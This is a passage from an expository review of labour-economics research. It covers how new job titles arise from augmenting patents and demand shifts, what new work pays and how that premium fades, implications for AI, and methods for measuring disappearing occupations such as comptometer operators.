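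The 2024 study by Autor and colleagues, which relies on imputed employment, found that new job titles were spread across occupations in much the same way as existing work between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, new work became scarce, relative to existing work, in construction, transportation, production and clerical jobs. Among college graduates, new professional work fully offset that decline. Among people with no more than a high school education, most of the replacement came from low-paid personal and health services. The later write-ins support this. Among workers with less than four years of college, production and clerical jobs accounted for more than 40 per cent of new work in the 1940s, but less than 25 per cent in recent years, when health and personal services accounted for more.

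The move away from factories and offices also changed the kind of new work people do. Autor and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to classify whether each new title came from a change in technology. They checked 100 of its answers by hand and agreed with 95. Technology-linked titles made up 46 per cent of employment in new work in 1950 and 33 per cent in 2011–2023, when they employed 6.0 per cent of all workers. The model put 55 per cent of new titles from all the editions in this category, so a typical new technical title seems to employ fewer people than a typical new title in services or management.

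## What makes new work appear

New job titles appear far more often in some occupations than in others. Autor and colleagues (2024) tested whether new titles follow inventions that give workers more to offer, and whether they follow growth in customer demand. Inventions were harder to test because some create work and others take it away, and the researchers had to separate the two kinds for hundreds of occupations over eight decades.

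### Matching patents to occupations

The researchers used the full text of US utility patents (which cover how an invention works, not how it looks) from 1920 to 2018. Some inventions are never patented, and companies are more likely to patent those that would be hard to keep secret. But the researchers considered patents the best detailed and consistent record available.

They then separated what workers put into a job from what the job produces. They counted a patent as an automation innovation if it resembled an occupation's tasks, because it may describe a machine that can do them. They counted a patent as an augmentation innovation if it resembled the occupation's products or services, because it may improve or extend them. They took the tasks from the duties listed in the Dictionary of Occupational Titles, after deleting any job titles that appeared there. They took the products and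 services from the job titles in the census index, since a title often names what the worker provides.

The researchers used a computer to reduce each patent, and each occupation's duties and titles, to nouns and verbs. They averaged the word embeddings in each text, giving distinctive words more weight, and used these averages to score how close the texts were. In each decade, they kept the closest 15 per cent of matches between patents and occupations, separately for titles and duties. An occupation's exposure is the number of patents matched to it, and a patent counts for more if later patents cite it more often than others of its age.

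For example, a 1999 patent for a "Method of strengthening and repairing fingernails" is close to the titles under "Miscellaneous personal appearance workers", which include "Technician, fingernail", so it adds to that occupation's augmentation exposure. The invention gives nail technicians another service to sell that a person still has to perform. A 1976 patent for an "Automatic mail processing apparatus" is close to the duties of mail and paper handlers, so it adds to their automation exposure.

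An automation innovation doesn't have to be a machine. For example, the method matches a 1979 patent for a "Wash-and-wear coat" to the duties of laundry and dry-cleaning workers, presumably because the owner of such a coat needs those workers less. No single match matters much, because most occupations are matched to dozens of patents in each decade and some to thousands.

The researchers use job titles both to find augmentation patents and to count new work, which risks circular reasoning. If "Technician, fingernail" enters the index, it may match patents about fingernails, which will then seem to explain the title. The researchers checked this by removing each decade's new titles before matching the patents, and the results were similar.

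The method separates automation from augmentation imperfectly. Occupations with more of one usually have more of the other, with a correlation of 0.63 for 1940–1980 and 0.74 for 1980–2018. Part of this correlation is probably real, since many technologies do some of a worker's tasks and also improve the product, and a growing market encourages both kinds of innovation. But Autor and colleagues accept that part of it may come from the method. The analysis therefore depends on occupations where exposure to the two differs. Between 1980 and 2018, machinists and cabinetmakers had much more automation than augmentation, while industrial engineers and operations researchers had more augmentation.

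### Which patents bring new titles

The researchers compared occupations in each decade from 1940 to 2018, using an equation of this form:

log(expected new titles) = β₁ × log(augmentation patents) + β₂ × log(automation patents) + controls

The controls account for the size of the occupation and for decades in which the Bureau added unusually many or few titles. The strictest version also compares occupations only within the same broad group, for example one kind of technician with another rather than technicians with cleaners. Because both sides are in logarithms, each β is the percentage change in new titles associated with a 1 per cent change in patents.

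In the strictest version, β₁ is 0.21, so an occupation with 10 per cent more augmentation patents gained about 2 per cent more new titles over the decade. Patent counts vary so widely across occupations that a gap of one standard deviation is roughly a thirtyfold difference, which would imply about twice as many new titles. New titles rose with augmentation patents within each of the 12 broad groups except transportation.

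When the researchers looked at automation patents alone, 10 per cent more patents went with 1.3 per cent more new titles. When they held augmentation exposure constant, the figure fell to 0.2 per cent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The first figure was higher because automation and augmentation patents tend to be linked to the same occupations. The data are compatible with anything from a 0.6 per cent fall to a 1 per cent rise, so a small effect is possible, but not one as large as that of augmentation.

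Autor and colleagues point out that employment grew more slowly in occupations with more automation patents and faster in those with more augmentation patents. If the automation measure were just a noisy copy of the augmentation measure, it would also fade when both are in the equation, but it would be related to employment growth in the same direction as the augmentation measure.

### Testing for cause and effect

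The comparison could still mislead if an occupation was growing for some other reason and that growth attracted both inventors and new specialisms. The researchers therefore used breakthroughs from two decades earlier as a source of patents that had little to do with current demand.

The 2024 study builds on work by Kelly and colleagues, who define a breakthrough as a patent that differs from those of the previous five years but resembles those of the next ten. Only the top tenth of patents by this measure in each decade count. Before 1920, breakthroughs were concentrated in engineering, transportation and manufacturing. They then shifted to chemistry, and after 1960 to information technology and electronics. Patenting as a whole made the same shifts about 20 years later. Breakthroughs did not tend to appear in fields where patenting had already been unusually heavy ten years earlier, which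 suggests that they prompt the later patenting.

The researchers matched each occupation to patents from 20 years earlier and checked whether these included more breakthroughs than average, given their total number. They then used only the part of the occupation's later exposure that these breakthroughs predicted. The table shows how much new titles change over a decade when one kind of exposure rises by 10 per cent and the other stays constant.

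| Exposure and method | 1940–2018 | 1940–1980 | 1980–2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, direct comparison | +2.1% | +2.6% | +1.4% |
| Augmentation, predicted by breakthroughs | +2.0% | +2.5% | +1.5% |
| Automation, direct comparison | +0.2% | +0.9% | −0.5% |
| Automation, predicted by breakthroughs | +0.4% | +1.6% | −1.3% |

The two methods give very similar estimates for augmentation, which is good evidence that augmentation innovations cause new titles to appear. The test relies on the assumption that old breakthroughs affect today's titles only through the later patents they inspire, which nobody can check directly. None of the automation estimates differs reliably from zero. The ones based on breakthroughs are too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as augmentation's, so the evidence that automation brings no new titles comes mostly from the direct comparison.

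The effect of augmentation also seems to have weakened after 1980, when the same increase in augmentation patents brought only a little more than half as many additional titles as before. Autor and colleagues doubt that the Bureau's irregular updates explain this, because missing titles in all occupations would lower the counts without changing which occupations gained most. But if the Bureau missed titles mainly in heavily patented fields such as computing, the effect would look weaker than it was. The estimates for 1940–1980 that use breakthroughs are also less certain, because breakthroughs predicted later patents less well in that period.

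### Changes in what people buy

Technology can't easily explain the appearance of job titles such as "Sommelier" or "Drama therapist". In the theory behind the 2024 study, a growing market also encourages specialisation, as it did in nail care. To test this, the researchers needed changes in demand that came from outside the occupations.

To study the effect of falling demand, they used the surge in Chinese imports from the early 1990s, which hit some American manufacturers much harder than others. They measured the surge by China's exports to other rich countries, so that events within the United States would not distort it. An occupation was more exposed if more of its workers were in the affected industries. Between 1990 and 2018, occupations with 10 per cent more exposure gained about 1.8 per cent fewer new titles. Import competition therefore reduced both new specialisms and jobs in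 these occupations.

The researchers also checked whether the same occupations had been short of new titles before the imports arrived. They found no clear relationship for 1970–1990. This is only mildly reassuring, because the estimates are too imprecise to exclude an earlier effect as large as the later one.

To study rising demand, they used the ageing of the population. People of different ages buy different things, so changes in the age structure predict which industries will grow. From 1980 to 2018, occupations with 10 per cent more exposure to this growth had about 1.5 per cent more new job titles. Both estimates hold constant the occupation's augmentation patents and the change in its share of employment, so they don't simply reflect larger occupations having more titles.

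Demand and technology affected different parts of the workforce. The ageing population helps explain new job titles among housekeepers, waiters, food preparation workers and licensed practical nurses, while augmentation patents explain most of the new titles among electrical engineers and computer systems analysts. Across occupations, their effects were almost uncorrelated. This fits the finding that new work for people without a college degree has moved into personal and health services, where patents are scarce.

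### Factories built for the Second World War

Patents and imports affect occupations nationwide. Autor and colleagues (2026) studied a more local cause, the large factories that the US government financed for wartime production. They took their list of counties from Garin and Rothbaum, who had found that the plants brought lasting employment growth.

The researchers compared counties that received plants worth at least $10 million with counties that received none. They excluded major manufacturing centres and the neighbours of counties with plants, and adjusted for differences in population, industry, wages and geography in 1940. They used census write-ins to measure the share of workers in job titles added since 1930.

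By 1950, that share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and 0.61 points higher among manufacturing workers. Titles linked to technology made up between 85 and 90 per cent of the difference. In 1940, before the plants existed, the overall gap was 0.03 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Technology-linked titles were 0.05 points more common in those counties that year, but this could easily be chance.

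Newcomers could have brought the new work with them, so the researchers also followed about four million people between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. People who had worked in 1940 in a county that later got a plant were 1.45 percentage points more likely to be in new work in 1950 than people elsewhere. Most of that gap disappeared once the researchers compared people who had been in the same occupations in 1940, but a gap of 0.40 points remained between similar people, against an average of 5.7 per cent in new work. Much of the new work therefore probably went to people who already lived in those counties.

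The study gives good evidence that public investment can draw people into new kinds of work, but the effect is modest, and much too small to explain all of the 2.5 per cent rise in lifetime earnings that Garin and Rothbaum found among men born in these counties. Since the census index is a national list, comparing counties shows where people took up new titles, not whether the plants led the Bureau to add them. Some of that work might have appeared in other counties if the government had built the plants there. The plants brought new orders and new machinery together, so the study can't separate the effect of demand from that of technology.

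### What this implies for AI

AI can augment and automate work at the same time. The 2024 study has many examples of software that augmented one occupation and automated another. Between 2010 and 2018, the patents that augmented computer scientists most often automated the work of technicians and clerical staff. A patent for "storing confidential information", for instance, matched the titles of computer scientists and the duties of billing clerks. If AI follows this pattern, the new job titles it creates will appear mostly in occupations whose services it extends, and the people who lose tasks will often be in other occupations.

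The same results suggest that automation by AI need not prevent new titles but will do little to produce them. New specialisms are also more likely where cheaper services lead customers to buy much more. However, the data stop in 2018, and the index lists only work that people do, so Autor and colleagues could not measure new tasks that machines do from the start. An AI system might take over many of the tasks it helps to create.

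They left open whether AI would tip the balance towards automation, but suggested that their method might help answer the question because AI is well represented in patents. The method can show which occupations are more exposed than others. It is less suited to showing whether AI as a whole automates more than it augments, because the researchers keep the closest 15 per cent of matches for both titles and duties, however close those matches are.

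*Augmenting or Automating Labor?* (Marguerit, 2025) is the closest study of AI itself. It measures exposure to "automation AI" and "augmentation AI" separately in the United States from 2015 to 2022. To isolate cause and effect, Marguerit used AI development in countries with few economic ties to the United States, because American demand is unlikely to have driven it. Augmentation AI led to more new job titles and higher wages in high-skilled occupations. Automation AI reduced new titles, employment and wages in low-skilled occupations, whereas the 2024 study found that automation had no clear effect on new titles. Marguerit's results mostly concern AI from before chatbots spread, so they may not hold for generative AI.

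Other studies of AI patents define the categories differently. Many follow the economist Michael Webb, who took verb-noun pairs, such as "diagnose" and "disease", from patent titles and looked for them in task descriptions. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) notes that Webb's keyword search for AI patents can miss relevant ones and include unrelated ones. Webb's approach also covers only tasks, so it has no separate measure of augmentation.

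*AI, Jobs, and the Automation Trap* (2025) reports that the vast majority of AI patents are geared more toward replacing workers than collaborating with them. It bases this on the kind of task, treating predictable work that people do alone as suited to replacement. It doesn't test whether the invention improves what the occupation sells, so the same patent could count as automation in this paper and as augmentation in the 2024 study.

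Records of how people use AI are more recent than patents, but they give no clearer answer. *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025), a study by the AI company Anthropic, classified conversations with its chatbot, Claude. It labelled 57 per cent augmentative, meaning that the person worked with the AI, for example by refining its answers or learning from it. In the other 43 per cent, the person handed the task over. *The AI Skills Shift* (2026) also used Anthropic's data and put augmentation at 78.7 per cent. It counted patterns of use for each task instead of conversations, so the higher figure doesn't show that people had started to collaborate more.

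These percentages describe how individuals used a chatbot, while the 2024 study classified inventions by their effect on an occupation's tasks and products. A web designer who lets Claude write a whole page has automated a task, but may use the time saved to offer clients something new. Someone who refines Claude's answers may be doing work that used to require a specialist. Anthropic's researchers acknowledge that automating simple tasks can enhance people's work on a larger project.

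*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) found that people automate and augment most tasks with Claude about equally often, so the distinction between automating and augmenting is useful only for the few tasks that lean strongly one way. In *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (2026), trends in unemployment risk looked similar whether the researchers ranked occupations by automating or augmenting use. By contrast, *The (Short-Term) Effects of Large Language Models on Unemployment and Earnings* (2025) cites payroll evidence from Brynjolfsson and colleagues that employment fell where AI automated tasks but not where it augmented work. Neither the unemployment result nor the payroll result concerns new titles.

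Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026), in *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, distinguish five kinds of technological change: labour-augmenting, capital-augmenting, automating, expertise-levelling and new task-creating. They argue that only the last is unambiguously good for workers, because it creates demand for expertise that nobody needed before. On this view, a tool that helps people do their existing jobs faster may augment them without creating new work. The 2024 study's augmentation measure can't make this distinction, because it counts any invention that resembles what an occupation provides.

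Estimates of how much of today's AI creates new tasks still rest largely on impressions. The Hamilton Project, the Brookings Institution programme that published the paper, says the evidence that developers concentrate on automation is anecdotal. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* notes that studies of AI and labour demand naturally focus on existing occupations, because those have data. To repeat the 2024 test for generative AI, researchers would need recent AI patents and a list of the job titles the Census Bureau has added since 2018, with dates.

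## What new work pays and how long that lasts

New work can last in four senses. A job title can stay in use. People can keep getting jobs under it. Those jobs can keep paying more than older kinds of work. And someone who has moved into new work can keep doing new work, under the same title or a later one. One of these can continue after another has stopped. For example, a title may stay in use after the extra pay has gone, or keep gaining workers after most of its first holders have left.

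### Titles and the people who hold them

The census index keeps job titles that have fallen out of use, so it can't show which ones survive. The best evidence comes from books, where Autor and colleagues (2024) found that mentions of titles decline by 20 to 50 per cent from their peak. The typical title therefore keeps at least half of its peak use for decades, though some must fall much further. Authors may also write less about an occupation once readers are used to it, so fewer mentions need not mean fewer workers.

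In their 2026 study, Autor and colleagues followed people between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. In 1940, 2.2 per cent of them held job titles that were new in the 1930s, and the results imply that roughly 2.6 per cent did in 1950. This suggests that those titles were still gaining workers in their second decade.

Technologies may take even longer to peak. Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo (2026), in *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change*, traced 6,259 technologies through patents, Wikipedia and 300 million job postings. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research digest *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), a technology's presence in the labour market peaks 35 years after its introduction. Technologies aren't job titles, but this suggests that work connected with an invention can keep spreading for a generation.

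### Who does new work

Education makes the clearest difference to who does new work. Autor and colleagues compared people in the same occupation, industry and county, and adjusted for other personal characteristics. In 2011–2023, 18.3 per cent of all workers were in new work. People with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to be in new work than people who had only finished high school, and people with a bachelor's degree were 1.6 points more likely. In 1950, when the average was 7.2 per cent, graduates were 1.3 points ahead.

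Age made less difference in the same comparison for 2011–2023. Workers aged 30 to 54 were 0.4 points less likely to be in new work than those under 30, and workers aged 55 to 64 were 0.8 points less likely. Without the adjustment for occupation, industry and county, workers aged 30 to 54 were 1.3 points more likely to be in new work than those under 30, presumably because people move into occupations with many new titles, such as management, as they get older.

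New work is also 0.4 points more common in cities, even among people in the same county and occupation. Women are 1.1 points more likely than men to do it, and self-employed people are 3.0 points less likely than employees. Autor and colleagues suggest that younger and more educated people find it easier to acquire new expertise. Their data fit this explanation but don't test it, and employers may instead prefer to hire such people for unfamiliar roles.

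### The new-work premium

Educated people in cities earn more in any kind of work, so a simple comparison of pay would flatter new work. To estimate the new-work premium, the researchers used an equation of this form:

log(annual earnings) = β × (1 if the person is in new work, 0 if not) + controls

Multiplying β by 100 gives the premium in log points, which are close to percentages when they are small. A premium of 1.8 log points is 1.8 per cent, 9.1 log points is 9.6 per cent, and 45.1 log points is 57 per cent. In the table, the premium shrinks as the comparison gets stricter. Each row keeps the controls from the rows above it.

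| Controls | All new work, 2011–2023 | Technology-linked | Other new work | All new work, 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey year only | 15.6 | 45.1 | 1.3 | 9.0 |
| Census occupation | 2.7 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Personal characteristics | 2.5 | 5.8 | 1.1 | 2.4 |
| Industry and county | 1.8 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

Most of the raw pay gap exists because new titles are more common in well-paid occupations. Among similar workers in the same occupation, industry and county, the premium for a new title is only 1.8 log points, or about $1,100 a year on earnings of $60,000. Technology-linked titles pay nearly four times the premium of other new titles, which fits the idea that they require expertise that is harder to acquire.

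*New Skills, Higher Pay* (Koll, Li and Tavares, 2026) finds a similar figure in American job advertisements. Among postings from the same firm, occupation, industry, county and year, those that listed at least one newly emerging skill offered 2 to 4 per cent higher pay. These are advertised wages, and a new skill is narrower than a new job title, but the similar figures make it less likely that the census result comes from how Autor and colleagues matched titles.

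With 18 million workers in the sample, chance is not a serious worry, but people who take up new work might have earned more anyway. Autor and colleagues accept this, but say it would not explain why people with high earning potential keep reporting new titles. One possible explanation is that specialists describe their jobs in more detail, and a detailed description is more likely to match a new title than "engineer" alone. The premium might then partly reflect specialisation, whether the specialty is new or old. The researchers also used annual earnings without adjusting for hours, so longer hours may account for some of the premium.

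### Why older titles pay less

The researchers tested whether the premium shrinks as a skill spreads by estimating it separately for job titles introduced in different periods, again with all the controls and for workers in 2011–2023.

| When the index added the title | All new work | Technology-linked | Other new work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2018 | 4.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2000 | 1.6 | 3.9 | 0.9 |
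| 1970–1980 | −0.8 | 0.2 | −1.3 |

In like-for-like comparisons, the newest titles pay the most, and those from the 1970s pay about the same as older work or slightly less. But with adjustment only for survey year, titles from the 1970s have the largest premium, at 18.0 log points, and the newest have the smallest, at 14.1. With controls only for occupation, the newest titles have a premium of 7.7 log points, while the two older groups are almost level, at 0.6 and 0.8. The evidence that recent titles pay more is therefore stronger than the evidence for a difference between the two older groups.

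The table is a snapshot, so it cannot show whether premiums fade as titles age. Titles from the 1970s were several decades old when these surveys took place, so they differ from recent titles in both age and generation. Perhaps they paid well in 1980 and lost their advantage, or perhaps they never paid much and jobs with titles from the 2000s require more of workers. Researchers would have to follow the same titles over time to tell these explanations apart.

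Splitting titles by their link to technology helps somewhat in explaining the pattern. If the pattern arose only because recent technical work is unusually demanding, it should appear only in the technology column, but it appears in both. Autor and colleagues argue that fading is therefore the more likely explanation, because it is hard to see why recent titles of both kinds would be intrinsically better paid. The split rules out the most obvious alternative, but not a general change such as new titles of every kind becoming more specialised.

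Data from the 1950 census suggest that generations do differ. Titles added between 1930 and 1950 were at most about 20 years old then, but they paid a premium of only 1.4 log points, compared with 4.7 for titles of a similar age in recent surveys. For technology-linked titles, the premiums were 2.2 and 9.1. The premiums in the two periods should be close if every generation started at the same premium and lost it at the same rate. The comparison is rough, because the researchers used a different matching method for each period and only 70 to 75 per cent of the earnings in the 1950 file are correct. But the gaps are large enough that some of the decline by vintage may come from differences between generations.

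Autor and colleagues report a "steeper decay" for the technology-linked premium in their results section but call it more durable in their conclusion, a description MIT's Stone Center repeats in its brief on the paper. Their table supports both descriptions, depending on the measure. From the newest vintage of job titles to the oldest, the technology-linked premium drops by 8.9 log points and the non-technical premium by 4.4. But titles from 1980–2000 keep 43 per cent of the newest technical premium, compared with 28 per cent of the newest non-technical one. Extra pay for technical work seems to start higher and stay worthwhile for longer, though both premiums have disappeared among titles from the 1970s.

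Because the list of titles stops at 2018, these estimates leave open how long any extra pay in AI-era roles will last.

### The same workers ten years later

The pay premium for a new job title can fade while the people who first held it continue to do well, so the researchers returned to the workers they had linked between the 1940 and 1950 censuses. Of those in new work in 1940, 19.0 per cent were in new work in 1950, compared with 7.2 per cent of those who had been in older work. People in new work in 1940 were therefore more than twice as likely as others to be in new work a decade later, although about four in five had left it.

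New work in 1950 included titles from both the 1930s and the 1940s, so people could stay in it by keeping their old title or moving to a newer one. The study's results imply that, of the people in new work in 1940, about 8.5 per cent still had a title from the 1930s ten years later and about 10.5 per cent had one from the 1940s. Titles from the 1930s gained workers overall, even though more than nine in ten of the people who held them in 1940 no longer did in 1950.

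These figures probably exaggerate the turnover. Someone who wrote "automatic welding machine operator" in 1940 and "welder" in 1950 would be counted as leaving new work even if they had kept the same job. The war also disrupted careers in that decade. The linking method relies on last names, so it finds men much more often than women.

People in new work in 1940 were 5.8 percentage points more likely than others to hold a title from the 1940s in 1950, but only 1.3 points more likely than similar people who had worked in the same occupation, industry and county. Most of the difference thus seems to come from working in a place or occupation where new titles keep appearing, and less of it from a personal knack for new kinds of work.

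People who had done new work in the past also earned slightly more. With all the controls, people in new work in 1950 earned 3.6 log points more than others that year, and people who had been in new work in 1940 earned 1.0 log point more, whether or not they were still in new work. Adjusting for what each person had earned in 1940 lowers these figures to 3.4 and 0.7, and the 0.7 is only marginally distinguishable from zero.

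Autor and colleagues tentatively interpret this as a return on expertise that people keep. The NBER digest goes further and calls it evidence of durable expertise rather than selection. That is too strong, because earnings in 1940 capture only part of what makes one worker more productive than another, and a young person's pay that year might be a poor predictor of later prospects.

### Spreading skills and dying skills

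Extra pay can fade because more people learn the skill or because employers stop wanting it. Autor and colleagues can't distinguish between these causes, but other research is relevant to each.

Hassan and colleagues built a model of the first process. College-educated workers learn new technologies faster than others, and their advantage shrinks as each technology becomes standardised. In a simple version, set out in the earlier draft *New Technologies and the College Premium* (2025), the pay of college workers relative to others is:

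relative pay = (demand for college workers ÷ demand for others)^(1/σ) × (college workers ÷ others)^(−1/σ)

Here σ measures how easily one kind of worker can replace the other. Each demand term adds up the demand from all the technologies in use, and young technologies put more weight on college workers. Suppose that young technologies give college workers a weight of 0.57 and old ones a weight of 0.34, that half the technologies are young, and that σ is 2. If the young share rises to three quarters, college workers' pay relative to other workers' rises by about 12 per cent. It falls back when the young share returns to one half.

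In this model, faster invention raises the college premium only temporarily, even if the faster pace continues, because the new technologies eventually grow old too. According to the digest, the share of a technology's jobs that require a degree falls from 57 per cent when it emerges to 34 per cent 80 years later. The number of new technologies rose from 25–30 a year before 1970 to nearly 250 a year in the late 1980s, then fell to about 100 by the mid-2000s. When Hassan and colleagues put this surge into the model, it produced a 32 per cent rise in the college premium between 1980 and 2010, followed by the start of a reversal.

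The model fits the data impressively well, but that doesn't settle whether the new-work premium fades with age. The model assumes that every generation of technology follows the same path, which the census snapshot can't establish. The postings cover only 2011 to 2023, so they can't track any technology over 80 years.

The college wage premium fell from 0.626 in 2022 to 0.575 in 2026, a drop of about 8 per cent, according to a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The College Wage Premium in the Generative AI Era* (2026). The paper attributes some 28 per cent of that drop to slower wage growth in occupations exposed to generative AI. If generative AI counts as a burst of new technology, the model would predict a rising premium, at least at first. The burst may be too recent to show up in the data, or AI may be taking over graduates' tasks, a possibility the simple version of the model leaves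 out.

Scarce expertise spreads partly through training. *Expertise at Work* (Salomons, vom Baur and Zierahn-Weilage, 2025) links five decades of changes in Germany's legally binding vocational curricula to breakthrough technologies. An earlier version, *The Supply of Expertise* (2024), reported that workers with the new skills earned more, especially in occupations exposed to technology, and were more likely to stay in the occupation they had trained for. Older workers already in those occupations saw their wages fall.

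In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers*, Deming and Noray (2020) studied skills that go out of date by comparing job postings from 2007 and 2019 by the same employers, for the same occupations in the same cities. A skill counted as new if it was common in 2019 and had been absent or at least 20 times rarer in 2007. About 29 per cent of the 2019 postings listed at least one new skill, and the share was 47 per cent in computing and mathematical jobs. In those jobs, about 16 per cent of the 2007 postings listed a skill that was obsolete by 2019.

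Their model treats a career as a race between learning and obsolescence:

earnings in year t = w × (H + (t − 1) × a) × (1 − δ)^(t − 1)

H is what a person learned in school, a is what they learn each year on the job, δ is the share of the job's tasks that are new each year, and w is the going rate of pay. Someone who starts with 100 units of skill and learns 10 a year has 200 units after ten years if nothing goes out of date, but only about 120 if 5 per cent of the tasks change every year.

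Deming and Noray found that computer science and engineering graduates earned about 45 per cent more than a comparison group of other graduates early in their careers, but only 33 per cent more by age 50. The decline came from the jobs rather than the degrees. Graduates in other subjects who took computing or engineering jobs began with a premium of nearly 40 per cent, which halved within a decade, while computer science and engineering graduates in other kinds of work saw their advantage grow. The study mostly compared people of different ages in the same years, so differences between generations may explain part of the decline. However, Deming and Noray found a similar pattern in surveys of graduates going back to 1993.

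Many of these graduates eventually leave technical work. At 26, 59 per cent of those with computer science or engineering degrees worked in computing or engineering, but by 50 only 41 per cent did. Most of the decline came from moves into management. Others learn new tools. Deming and Noray cite a study by Horton and Tambe of what happened after Apple announced that it would stop supporting Adobe Flash, a program for animating web pages. Demand for Flash skills collapsed, but programmers quickly picked up other technical skills, so their wages didn't suffer.

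## How disappearing work is measured

The census index shows when a job title appeared but not when it fell out of use, so Autor and colleagues consider it unsuitable for measuring obsolescence. To study disappearing work, economists have instead used occupation counts, old newspaper advertisements, individual census records, patents and government job forecasts.

These records show different kinds of loss. Some job titles disappear. American employers stopped advertising in the 1970s for comptometer operators, who worked a type of mechanical calculator. Some occupations shrink but survive. Telephone operators still have their own entry in the official employment projections for 2024–2034, a century after machines began replacing most of them. Other jobs keep their title but lose a task, as when cash machines took over much of the cash handling that bank tellers used to do. Lost tasks are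 the hardest to trace because few records describe what workers did all day several decades ago.

### Occupations that dropped out of the census

The simplest method is to take an old list of occupations and check which still exist. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, followed the 271 occupations of the 1950 census to 2010. The Census Bureau merges occupations that become too small, so Bessen checked each one that it had renamed or combined with others. Bessen attributed only one disappearance, elevator operators, largely to automation. Others disappeared because they lost their customers, as boardinghouse keepers did, or because people stopped using the technology they depended on, as happened to telegraph operators. Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950*, which relies on a report by Quartz, attributes 32 disappearances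 to lost demand, five to obsolescence and one to automation. More than 230 occupations therefore survived in some form.

This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. An occupation that has lost nine tenths of its workers still counts as a survivor, so telephone operators are included. The result also depends on Bessen's definition of automation as a machine reducing the labour needed for a task. Telegraph operators lost their jobs to new technology, but by that definition they were not automated, because customers switched to other ways of sending messages.

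Bessen's main point is that automating most of an occupation has very different economic effects from automating all of it. Full automation eliminates the jobs, but if people still do a small part of the work, cheaper output may bring in enough customers to keep them busy. During the nineteenth century, machines took over 98 per cent of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose, which means output must have grown more than fiftyfold.

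Bessen gives bank tellers as a modern example. Cash machines made branches cheaper to run, banks opened more of them, and from 2000 the number of full-time-equivalent tellers grew by 2.0 per cent a year. But Autor and colleagues list tellers among the occupations that lost ground between 1980 and 2018. Both findings can be true because they cover different years, and whether an occupation is disappearing can depend on the years a researcher chooses. Bank employment fell during the 1990s before recovering, so a count from 2000 begins near a low point, and Bessen's paper came out too early to include the last years before 2018.

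A fall in an occupation's headcount also doesn't show where its work went. Desktop publishing software let graphic designers lay out pages themselves, so the number of typesetters fell and the number of designers rose. Airline kiosks moved work from ticket agents to passengers, so airlines needed fewer agents, though the total labour may not have fallen.

Still, counting the jobs that have disappeared is a useful check on predictions. In 2013 Frey and Osborne, with a group of machine learning researchers, judged 37 occupations to be fully automatable with the technology of the day, including accountants, bank loan officers and couriers. Bessen noted three years later that none of them had been completely automated. Three years is a short time, but the result shows why judging that an occupation could be automated can't replace measuring whether it has declined.

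### Titles that employers stopped advertising

Job advertisements are more detailed than occupation counts, and they show when a job title disappears as well as when it appears. Atalay and Sarada (2020), in *Firm Technology Upgrading Through Emerging Work* (earlier drafts were titled *Emerging and Disappearing Work, Thriving and Declining Firms*), used 9.26 million ads from the *Boston Globe*, the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* between 1940 and 2000. Dropping job titles with fewer than 20 ads left 5.21 million.

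For each title, they arranged the ads by year and picked out three dates:

- entry: the year by which 1 per cent of the title's ads had appeared
- midpoint: the year by which 50 per cent had appeared
- exit: the year by which 99 per cent had appeared

They weighted each year by the title's share of all ads so that years with more advertising would not count more. Using the first and last percentiles instead of the first and last ads keeps a few stray ads from moving the dates.

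| Title | Ads | Entry | Midpoint | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comptometer operator | 5,772 | 1941 | 1952 | 1974 |
| Figure clerk | 4,544 | 1950 | 1970 | 1988 |

At their peak around 1950, comptometer operators accounted for 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of all the ads. The exit date looks right, since electronic calculators were replacing the machines in the 1970s. The entry date of 1941 is clearly later than the job's real start, because offices had used comptometers since the 1880s. It is 1941 only because the newspaper data start in 1940. Exit dates are also limited by the data. None can be later than 2000, so a title that was still in steady use that year and one that was about to disappear can get nearly the same date. The method works best for titles that appeared and disappeared well within the six decades.

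Atalay and Sarada compared their entry dates with Lin's lists of new titles. Titles that were new to the 2000 census index had entered the newspapers 11.1 years later, on average, than titles already in the 1965 Dictionary of Occupational Titles. This supports the order of the entry dates, though some titles reached official lists very late. "Portrait photographer" was new to the index in 2000, but a tenth of its ads had appeared before 1965. The exit dates are harder to trust because Atalay and Sarada had no similar list of titles that had disappeared to compare them with.

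The ads also show what disappearing work paid, though only about 190,000 of them stated a salary. Among ads from 1970 to 2000 in the same occupation, titles that would disappear ten years sooner offered about 3 per cent less, holding constant the date the title entered use. Ads from before 1970 show no such gap. Any extra pay employers offered to attract people to disappearing jobs was too small to outweigh whatever made these jobs less valuable.

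Firms that advertised for job titles that were about to disappear were more likely to close soon afterwards. Some old work may therefore disappear along with the businesses that used it, while surviving businesses hire for other work. Atalay and Sarada built a model in which firms either update their technology or are replaced by new firms. Weighting firms by sales, they estimated that new firms account for 55 per cent of the updating. The model assumes that firms with obsolete technology close, so the estimate doesn't prove that outdated work causes firms to close.

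Ads have two other weaknesses as a record of decline. These three newspapers overrepresented managerial, financial and administrative jobs relative to the workforce, so they are a poor guide to vanishing factory work. More importantly, ads record hiring, and employers can stop hiring for an occupation long before its last worker retires, so the exit date may come well before the work ends.

### Bootmakers in Victorian Britain

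Only records of individual people can show whether an occupation shrank because workers lost their jobs or because new workers stopped entering it. In *Granular Occupational Data in 19th Century Britain*, Vipond (2022) noted that researchers had long sorted British census answers into about 800 categories, roughly one for each industry, although the original descriptions contain about 15,000 categories. In the thesis *Technological unemployment in Victorian Britain* (2024), Vipond used machine learning to extract these finer categories from the records of 180 million individuals between 1851 and 1911.

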